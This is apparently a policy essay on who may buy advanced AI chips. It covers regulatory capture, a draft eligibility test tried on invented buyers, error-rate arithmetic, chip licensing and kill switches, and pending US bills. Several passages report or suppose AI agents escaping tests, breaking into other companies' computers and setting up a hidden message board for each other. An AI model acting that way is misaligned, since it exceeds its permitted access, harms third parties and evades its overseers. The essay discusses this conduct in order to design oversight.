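Delay widens the gap. If the start-up had to wait six months for approval and pay its staff $1 million a month out of the same budget, it would have $9 million left, enough for 225 chips. The laboratory would keep training models on chips it already owned.

Compliance costs depend partly on size, because an auditor needs longer to inspect 125,000 chips than 500. A cost that rose in exact proportion to the number of chips would not put the start-up at a disadvantage. But much of the work is the same for every company, such as learning the rules, writing a safety framework and hiring a lawyer to check it. A regulator could reduce that work by publishing templates, as long as it then judged companies on what they did and not on how well they had filled in the forms.

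Chipmakers could gain from the same effect. *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, a forum post proposing chips that stop working without regular permission from a regulator, predicts that Nvidia would accept even onerous rules if they protected it from competitors. Nvidia might then push for increasingly difficult forms of verification that smaller chip companies could not afford to build. This is speculation, but it is a good reason for regulators to let several manufacturers comment before making one company's technology compulsory.

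### Cloud companies and chipmakers as gatekeepers

A government can save work by asking private firms to judge buyers. Shortly before BIS published the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, Alper and Freifeld reported for Reuters that the draft would make companies such as Google and Microsoft gatekeepers for chips abroad (*Major cloud providers could get key role in AI chip access*). These companies would report to the US government and keep Chinese customers out. In return, they could offer AI computing overseas without a licence for each project. Other companies would compete for licences to import a smaller number of chips into each country subject to a cap.

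Licensing a few large firms appeals to officials because they can watch them more easily than hundreds of small ones. But Google and Microsoft also develop and sell AI, so a start-up that could not get its own licence would have to rent chips from a competitor and reveal its customers and product plans to that competitor. The competitor could delay a promising start-up by asking for more documents, and the start-up would struggle to prove that this was not ordinary caution.

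The plan was not clearly a product of capture, at least as Wei and colleagues define it. A trade association whose members include Google complained that officials were rushing out the rule without consulting the industry. Officials may have favoured the largest companies simply for convenience. The effect on a small competitor would have been the same as under capture, so checking for corruption or lobbying would not have been enough to find the problem.

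A chipmaker that screens its own customers has a different conflict of interest, because it loses a sale whenever it refuses one. If a doubtful order would bring in $200 million of profit, and the chipmaker expects officials to discover one bad sale in ten, refusing the order would be more profitable only if the fine exceeded $2 billion. The fine needed would be lower if discovery also damaged the company's reputation, and higher if inspections were weak.

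Personal ties can make the conflict worse. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into possible export violations by Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive resigned after acknowledging a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). An investigation is not a finding of guilt. But whether or not the relationship affected a sale, Nvidia was supposed to judge a customer to which its own chief executive had a personal connection.

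The affair also gives some support to screening by sellers. US authorities say that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, 17 months before Evertiq's report on the criminal investigation. A chipmaker is not an independent judge of its customers, but it sees orders, delivery addresses and repair requests, so it may notice a suspicious customer before any official does.

A regulator could therefore require sellers to collect the facts and report doubtful orders, but make the final decision itself. Managers would have to declare personal and financial ties to buyers and stay out of decisions about those buyers. Sellers would also have to report refusals, so that a customer turned away by one could not simply go to another. The law could bar cloud companies' sales and research teams from seeing what customers disclose during screening.

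### Without a test, money decides

Supporters of an eligibility test can fairly reply that without one, a chipmaker would still have to choose whom to supply during a shortage. It would probably prefer customers that place huge orders and pay in advance. Amazon, unlike a start-up, can sign a contract for years of supply. Avoiding a captured regulator would therefore not give everyone chips on equal terms. Large companies would also benefit from having no safety rules, which is close to what most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared.

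This is a strong argument against giving up on tests because of capture, but it does less to justify any particular test. A start-up short of money can look for investors, but no amount of investment will let it buy restricted chips if the law excludes it. Because a test adds this legal barrier to the financial one, the regulator has to show that it keeps out real danger. The regulator could also help small buyers, for example by reserving part of a scarce supply for them. The oil quotas show the risk of doing this, since they gave small refiners larger shares than an efficient system would have, at the public's expense.

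### Safeguards and how well they work

Wei and colleagues suggest more technical staff for governments, independent funding, stricter ethics rules and more openness, but did not test any of these. The evidence from the eight cases is also patchy, though it shows how some safeguards fail.

Published reasons make favouritism easier to detect. Anyone can read why Norway's Council on Ethics recommended excluding Caterpillar and compare the case with others, which is impossible with American licence decisions. But publication did not protect the Council, whose newer assessments are confidential, and most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that openness alone would restrain companies. Openness should matter more when the test is a broad standard. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a forum post, argues that discretion gives companies more room for informal influence. Companies can lobby while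 officials write a rule, but a standard gives them a new chance each time officials apply it. A regulator could disclose its meetings with applicants as well as its decisions.

Deadlines protect buyers that would be harmed by a long wait. Stigler cites an estimate that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6% more than gas sold within a state, because of the expense and delay of federal reviews. A deadline does little if nothing happens when officials miss it, or if they can pause it by asking another question. Automatically approving an order for 100,000 chips because a deadline had passed would be reckless. It would be safer to let an applicant whose decision is overdue buy a small first batch, and to make the regulator explain the delay in public.

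Lower duties for small buyers deal directly with the fixed cost. The forum post on chips that need permission suggests that regulators could usually skip the audit for a company with 16 H100s, which is far less of a risk than one with 140,000. The start-up in the example above would keep all 500 of its chips if the full duties began at 1,000. But the threshold would give a company with 990 chips a reason not to buy 20 more, and a dishonest company could split its purchases among subsidiaries to stay below it. Duties that increase in steps would reduce the first problem, and counting the chips of all companies with the same owner together would reduce the second.

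Separate funding means that the regulator's budget should not depend on pleasing the companies it judges. The 25% charge on chips bound for China is a bad model because it rewards approvals. A yearly fee on large buyers, payable whether or not they pass, would avoid that incentive. Staff may still be lenient towards companies they hope to join. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected companies to hire the officials who wrote the first AI rules, and one compared the situation to the early nuclear industry, which had few experts outside it. Banning staff from joining a regulated company for two years after they leave would reduce this temptation, but it might also put off the engineers the regulator most needs.

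Expiry dates force officials to justify a barrier again. The airline board kept out new major airlines for more than 30 years, whereas the Select Agent Program's regular reviews have removed pathogens from its list. But lobbyists can time their campaigns to an expiry date, and a divided legislature might let a useful protection lapse by accident. It would be safer to put expiry dates on the parts most likely to favour existing companies, such as outdated computing thresholds and exemptions for data centres already built. Carrigan and Coglianese's account of such exemptions suggests they would raise newcomers' relative costs. Duties to report stolen models and missing chips could continue without an expiry date.

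## A draft eligibility test applied to invented buyers

The eight clauses below sketch an eligibility test that borrows what worked elsewhere. No legislature has proposed this text, and a real regulator would have to justify the numbers. The test is meant to prevent diversion, serious human rights abuses and catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm means a single incident in which an AI model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. U.S. Congress' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, uses the same figures. The regulator must approve any buyer that meets the conditions.

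1. Size. A buyer needs approval once it and all companies under the same control own or rent advanced chips with a combined TPP above 16 million, or about 1,000 H100s. Smaller buyers only register their identity.
2. Identity and ownership. The buyer names its directors, anyone who owns at least 25% of it and anyone else with substantial control. A buyer that rents out chips reports the same facts about each customer that rents the equivalent of more than 100 H100s.
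3. Disqualifying findings. The regulator may refuse a buyer if a court, or the regulator itself after a hearing, has found that in the past five years the buyer or a senior manager lied to a regulator about chips or safety tests, concealed a serious incident, diverted restricted hardware, or knowingly supplied computing power for a serious human rights abuse. To rely on any other misconduct, the regulator must explain in writing why it is as serious and how it relates to the law's purpose.
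4. Security. Every year an outside firm, chosen by the regulator, counts the chips in each data centre and certifies its protection against theft.
5. Safety framework. A buyer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations publishes a safety framework covering topics that the regulator lists. An auditor checks internal records to confirm that staff follow it.
6. Incidents. The buyer reports missing chips, stolen model weights and any loss of control over a model within 72 hours of learning of them. After a prompt report, the regulator may inspect the buyer or temporarily limit its new chips, but may not refuse it for the incident alone.
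7. Opinions. The regulator may not consider political opinions, lawful speech or a refusal to work for the government.
8. Decisions. The regulator decides within 60 days and gives written reasons. If it is late, the buyer may take a tenth of its order, up to 1,000 chips. In an emergency the regulator may hold back chips for 45 days. A refused buyer can appeal to an independent tribunal with the power to order approval. A refusal lasts at most three years and ends early if the buyer meets conditions stated in the decision.

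### What each clause is for and how to get round it

The size clause spares small companies the fixed costs of the full test. A thousand H100s running at top speed on 8-bit numbers would need about 19 months to perform 10²⁶ calculations, so few companies below the threshold could train a very large model. Counting chips also avoids a gap in the July bill. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer counts as "large" only if it has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI, so a laboratory with $20 billion from investors and no sales would escape the bill's duties for large developers. A buyer could get around the size clause by placing some of its chips with friendly companies that have different owners on paper.

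The identity clause is meant to prevent diversion, and it covers everyone regardless of nationality. Its weakness is that smugglers can set up a shell company online within hours or days for a few thousand dollars, as Tao Burga, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, points out in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. Under a 2025 US exception for small orders, firms in many countries could each receive up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, so ten shell companies could have ordered 17,000.

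The list of findings replaces "ethical" with acts an investigator can prove. A company might respond by settling every case without admitting anything, or by blaming a junior employee. Officials could also abuse the clause by opening hearings against one company and never investigating its rivals.

Under the security clause, inspectors can check how many chips the buyer has. A dishonest buyer could get the same machines counted twice by moving them between two sites, unless inspectors record serial numbers or visit both sites on the same day. Good inspectors may also be scarce. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, which may soon keep many of the qualified people busy.

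CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. The draft test includes an audit because a company can publish a framework and ignore it. Developers could still write promises too vague to break, so the regulator chooses the topics. They could also stop training just short of 10²⁶ calculations and then improve the model in a second run. The July bill addresses this by adding the calculations used in later substantial modifications to the original total, and a chip regulator should do the same.

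The incident clause rewards honesty, but the 72-hour reporting period begins only when the company learns of the problem. A manager could avoid having to report incidents by switching off the monitoring. The auditor would therefore have to check that the company was looking for incidents as well as reporting them.

The clause on opinions would have helped Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. It restrains officials, but they could evade it by giving a different reason for a refusal. A buyer could also misuse it by calling its refusal to admit inspectors a political protest, so the law should state that inspection duties apply whatever the buyer's motives.

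Much of the decisions clause follows the July bill's rules for emergency orders against dangerous models. Under those rules, the Commerce Secretary must state the basis for an order and the conditions for lifting it, justify the order if the developer asks for a hearing, and lift it once the developer meets the conditions. Officials could stretch the 60-day limit by repeatedly asking for more information. A buyer could submit an enormous, confusing application in the hope of collecting its first batch when the deadline passes.

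### A large laboratory with a recent incident

Suppose a laboratory that owns 150,000 advanced chips applies for 40,000 more. It has an excellent safety framework and clean security certificates. Seven weeks ago, AI agents it was testing escaped and broke into another company's computers. The laboratory told the regulator two days after its engineers noticed.

Under the draft, the regulator may not refuse the laboratory for this incident alone. It could send inspectors and limit the laboratory to 10,000 new chips until they confirm it has fixed the cause. The audit should also establish whether staff followed the framework. If they did, the framework needs changing, because the agents escaped anyway.

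The result would be different if emails showed that executives had known for a month. After a hearing, the regulator could find that they had concealed a serious incident and refuse the laboratory for up to three years. OpenAI has faced a similar accusation. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents hacked into a German website in May and turned it into a message board for each other, and that company officials knew weeks before the public did but kept quiet. Under the draft, the regulator would need to establish who knew what and when, and whether the company had told government officials privately.

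Critics could fairly call the first outcome lenient, since a company that has just lost control of its agents would get more chips. But the extra 10,000 would increase its stock by less than 7%, and a complete refusal would still leave it with the 150,000 it already has. An eligibility test therefore has the least effect on the buyer that could do the most damage.

### A twelve-person start-up

A start-up with twelve employees wants 300 H100s to develop software that analyzes medical scans. Together the chips come to about 4.7 million TPP, far below the threshold, so the company registers its owners and buys them. Police once arrested one of its founders at a protest, but the regulator has no reason to ask about the arrest, which would not count as a finding anyway.

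A year later the start-up wants to expand to 1,100 chips, or 17.4 million TPP. It now needs a security certificate, but its models are small enough that it doesn't need a safety framework. If it spends $1 million a month on staff, a 60-day wait costs $2 million, the price of 50 chips at $40,000 each. It might stop at 1,000 chips instead. Renting the other 100 would not avoid the requirement, because the size clause counts rented chips too.

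The draft handles this start-up reasonably well but would miss a malicious one of the same size. Twelve people with 300 chips could download a powerful published model and train away its safeguards. They would have no record and no incidents to report, and their registration would not reveal the plan.

### A university that publishes its models

A university group trains language models and publishes the weights for anyone to download. It uses 1,200 H100s that several departments share. The university is the buyer because it controls all the chips, and it needs approval.

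Running all 1,200 chips at full speed for 90 days would provide about 1.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. This is less than a fifth of the threshold for a safety framework, so the draft does not require one. The group owes the regulator a security certificate and incident reports, but it is free to publish its models. The certificate also covers the chips and any models the group has decided not to release, so it still has a purpose, although some officials would object that protecting weights from thieves is pointless if the group gives them away.

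It is less clear whether the ban on considering lawful speech protects the publication of weights. An article by the Institute for Law & AI describes a similar dispute over a 1998 copyright law. Courts had already held that computer code was expression, but still upheld a ban on distributing programs that broke anti-piracy encryption. A legislature should settle the point for models in advance. It could protect the publication of models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations and require larger developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether to publish, because nobody can withdraw a model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

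### A cloud company with unknown customers

A cloud company rents out 20,000 chips to anyone with an email address and a way to pay. It trains no models, its building is secure and no court has found against it. It fails the test because it cannot identify its larger customers. The regulator refuses it new chips and says it can reapply once it has collected the missing information.

The company finds twelve customers that each rent 95 chips, just under the reporting limit. All twelve were founded in the same month and pay from the same account. Together they rent 1,140 chips, so if one person controls them, that person should have applied for approval. A regulator that only checked forms would have missed this, and the company has a commercial reason not to look for it.

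Counting the chips would not have helped either, because even an accurate count does not show who is using them. Hashim and colleagues report that Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia, told Congress in December that he had not known about the diversion of chips to China through Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to that company.

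The cloud company passes the test once it identifies its customers. The regulator then knows who is renting the chips but knows little about what those customers do with them.

### How many harmless companies a good test refuses

Any test of this kind will make mistakes. Suppose 200 companies apply and 10 are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly refuses 10% of the rest:

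10 × 80% = 8 dangerous companies refused, so 2 get through

190 × 10% = 19 harmless companies refused

The regulator refuses 27 companies, and 19 of them, or 70%, are harmless. Harmless applicants so outnumber dangerous ones that even a low error rate affects many of them. The test is still useful, since the share of dangerous companies falls from 5% of applicants to 1.2% of those approved. Different figures would change the result considerably.

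| Situation | Dangerous, refused | Harmless, refused | Refusals that are wrong | Dangerous, approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 | 19 | 70% | 2 |
| Stricter test (catches 90%, wrongly refuses 20%) | 9 | 38 | 81% | 1 |
| Narrower test (catches 50%, wrongly refuses 1%) | 5 | About 2 | About 28% | 5 |
| 1,000 applicants, 10 of them dangerous | 8 | 99 | 93% | 2 |
| 200 applicants, 40 of them dangerous | 32 | 16 | 33% | 8 |

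The row with 1,000 applicants shows what could happen if a lower size threshold brought in 800 harmless small companies. The regulator would catch nobody new and wrongly refuse 80 more.

Whether a stricter test is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents. The original test stops 8 dangerous companies and wrongly refuses 19 others, or about 2.4 for each one stopped. The stricter version stops one more dangerous company and wrongly refuses another 19. The extra refusals would be justified if that company might cause a catastrophe, but not if it might resell a few dozen chips.

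Appeals can improve these numbers. Suppose all 27 refused companies appeal, and the tribunal reverses 80% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the right ones. About 15 harmless companies then get their chips, and on average just under one dangerous company does too. The tribunal would do worse if it relied on the same misleading evidence as the regulator.

A real regulator wouldn't know any of these percentages. It might discover that it had approved a dangerous company, but a refused company seldom gets the chance to prove it was harmless. The regulator could estimate its error rate by giving a sample of old applications to a second team that doesn't know the first decisions. This would show how often officials disagree, though both teams could make the same mistake. The arithmetic also gives every company equal weight, but one of the two dangerous companies approved might own more chips than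 the other 199 applicants combined.

### How a test drifts from its purpose

Lawmakers usually regulate something they can measure because they cannot measure what they care about. The Institute for Law & AI calls the measurable thing a proxy, and uses "governance misspecification" for a law that relies on a proxy that does not work. An imprecise proxy can still be worth using. A 55-mile-per-hour speed limit punishes some safe drivers and allows some dangerous driving, but it is far easier to follow and enforce than a rule to "drive safely".

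Sometimes a proxy stops working because technology changes. In 1992 Congress made buyers of digital recording equipment pay royalties, expecting that homes would soon have digital tape recorders. Its definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. A court later held that the law did not cover an early MP3 player, because the player copied music only from hard drives.

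People can also exploit the wording. A 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons "in orbit" around the Earth. The treaty did not cover missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, and it soon became clear that the Soviet Union planned to use them.

The draft test's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, a proxy for a model's power, will go out of date as methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests using broad tests of ability to decide when to lower such a threshold. If developers could match today's models with a quarter of the calculations, the threshold would fall to 2.5 × 10²⁵. The university's 1,200 chips could then reach it in about four months, and the group would need a safety framework. The summary of the July FRONTIER bill mentions a power to raise its computing threshold but none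 to lower it.

Incident reports could become a less reliable measure of safety as companies adapt to how the regulator uses them. Suppose the regulator inspects companies with many reports more often. Managers notice and tell staff to record minor escapes as software bugs. Reports fall, the regulator announces that safety has improved, and other companies copy the practice. After a few years, a low number of reports might mean that a company takes good precautions or that its lawyers are good at keeping incidents out of the reports.

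The institute recommends using fewer proxies, reviewing laws often and stating their purpose clearly. A stated purpose would help a tribunal interpret the test when a company has complied with its wording but defeated its purpose. But officials should not be able to use the stated purpose to ignore the wording whenever they prefer another result, because the rule would then become a broad standard again.

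### Regulating the use instead of the company

The best alternative is to regulate what anyone does with the chips, rather than judge whether a company deserves them. This is appealing because the malicious start-up has no record to judge and the large laboratory already has its chips.

Regulators could start with the hardware. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe "offline licensing", in which a chip works only while it holds a valid digital licence. In a simple version, the regulator issues a code that permits a certain amount of computing. The chip checks the regulator's digital signature, counts its own operations and stops or slows down when it has used up the allowance. The owner then needs a new code, which the regulator can deliver without a live connection to the chip, hence "offline".

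A regulator could use this to pause the laboratory's existing 150,000 chips, which it could not do by refusing to let the laboratory buy new ones. It could also attach conditions to a licence, such as a limit on how many chips the owner may connect. O'Gara and colleagues think chips might eventually produce verifiable reports on training without revealing the model or the data.

Owners have physical access to the chips and can attack them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the protections might have to withstand a hostile government, and that the same technology could help governments spy on people or suppress legitimate work. Chipmakers would need years to add some of these features, and the chips already in use would lack them.

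A location check would be quicker to introduce. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away and cannot be in Shanghai. Burga says leading chips can already do this. An owner could disconnect a smuggled chip, but officials would notice that it had stopped replying. In his proposal, a firm in a less trusted country could buy 200 H100s a year without a licence, or 1,700 if the chips had certified security features. This would give chipmakers a reason to add those features.

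To find out whether a model is dangerous, officials have to examine it before training, before staff use it or before its release. They can't learn this from a location check or a cap on computing power.

The US government already approves some releases informally. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the Trump administration had approved a broad launch. A statute could at least set out the grounds for such a decision and give the developer a way to challenge it.

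### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on the most advanced AI models. Hashim and colleagues note that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. As they describe the proposals, none would set rules on who may buy chips.

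| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) | Reps Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage | New Senate bill | Revised version of a July bill | Discussion draft |
| Main control | Approval before any release | Independent checks, with no binding federal safety standards | Government safety standards and testing |
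| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |

The MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, is the clearest example of use-based regulation. A company could release a model only if the model passed, however careless or admired the company was. But approval before release would come too late for harm that starts inside a company, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test at OpenAI.

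The SAFE AI Act deals with that problem by having officials test models before a company uses them internally. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require human oversight of their development, which in effect would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. According to Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), developers would also have to report incidents and could face civil penalties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to begin, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

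The FRONTIER Act depends more on judging the company. In the July version, the largest developers would hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their governance and precautions continuously. That organisation would judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This standard is as broad as "fit and proper", and two honest assessors could easily disagree about it. Regulating models therefore still requires judgement, but officials can test a model repeatedly, whereas they have to infer a company's character from its past.

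The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns, about a similar plan, that a requirement to test every model is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. It also suggests that with roughly five leading laboratories, the government might test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. That is a good argument for the SAFE AI Act's approach, provided Congress funds it.

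A narrower bill would require a means of stopping models, without judging the models themselves. Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. An inspector could check this by asking for a demonstration, without relying on the company's reputation. But a kill switch helps only if someone notices the danger and is willing to use it.

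### What judging the company still adds

Rules on use work only for companies that obey them. A smuggler will not submit its model for approval, and a criminal group has no product to release. A regulator that knows who owns the chips has somewhere to start looking, so the draft's identity and diversion clauses would be worth keeping even if Congress passed all three bills.

A company's honesty also affects how far officials can trust a test of its model. A developer could submit one version and run another, or leave out the results that worried its staff. If the company has lied to inspectors before, the regulator has good reason to demand original records and send its own engineers, and it can do both without forming a general opinion of the company's ethics.

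Security is another fact about the company rather than the model. A model might pass every safety test because its safeguards stop it from helping an attacker. But a thief who copied the weights could remove those safeguards, so the approval would offer little protection if the developer's data centre were easy to break into.

The draft's safety framework clause is easier to drop. If officials tested each large model directly, they would rely less on the developer's documents to judge its safety, and the chip regulator could check only ownership, diversion, security and honesty. A 2024 U.S. Senate bill would have put advanced models, AI chips and cloud services under a single review office. Such an office could compare a company's chip purchases with its declared training runs, and investigate a buyer that had 50,000 chips but declared no training.
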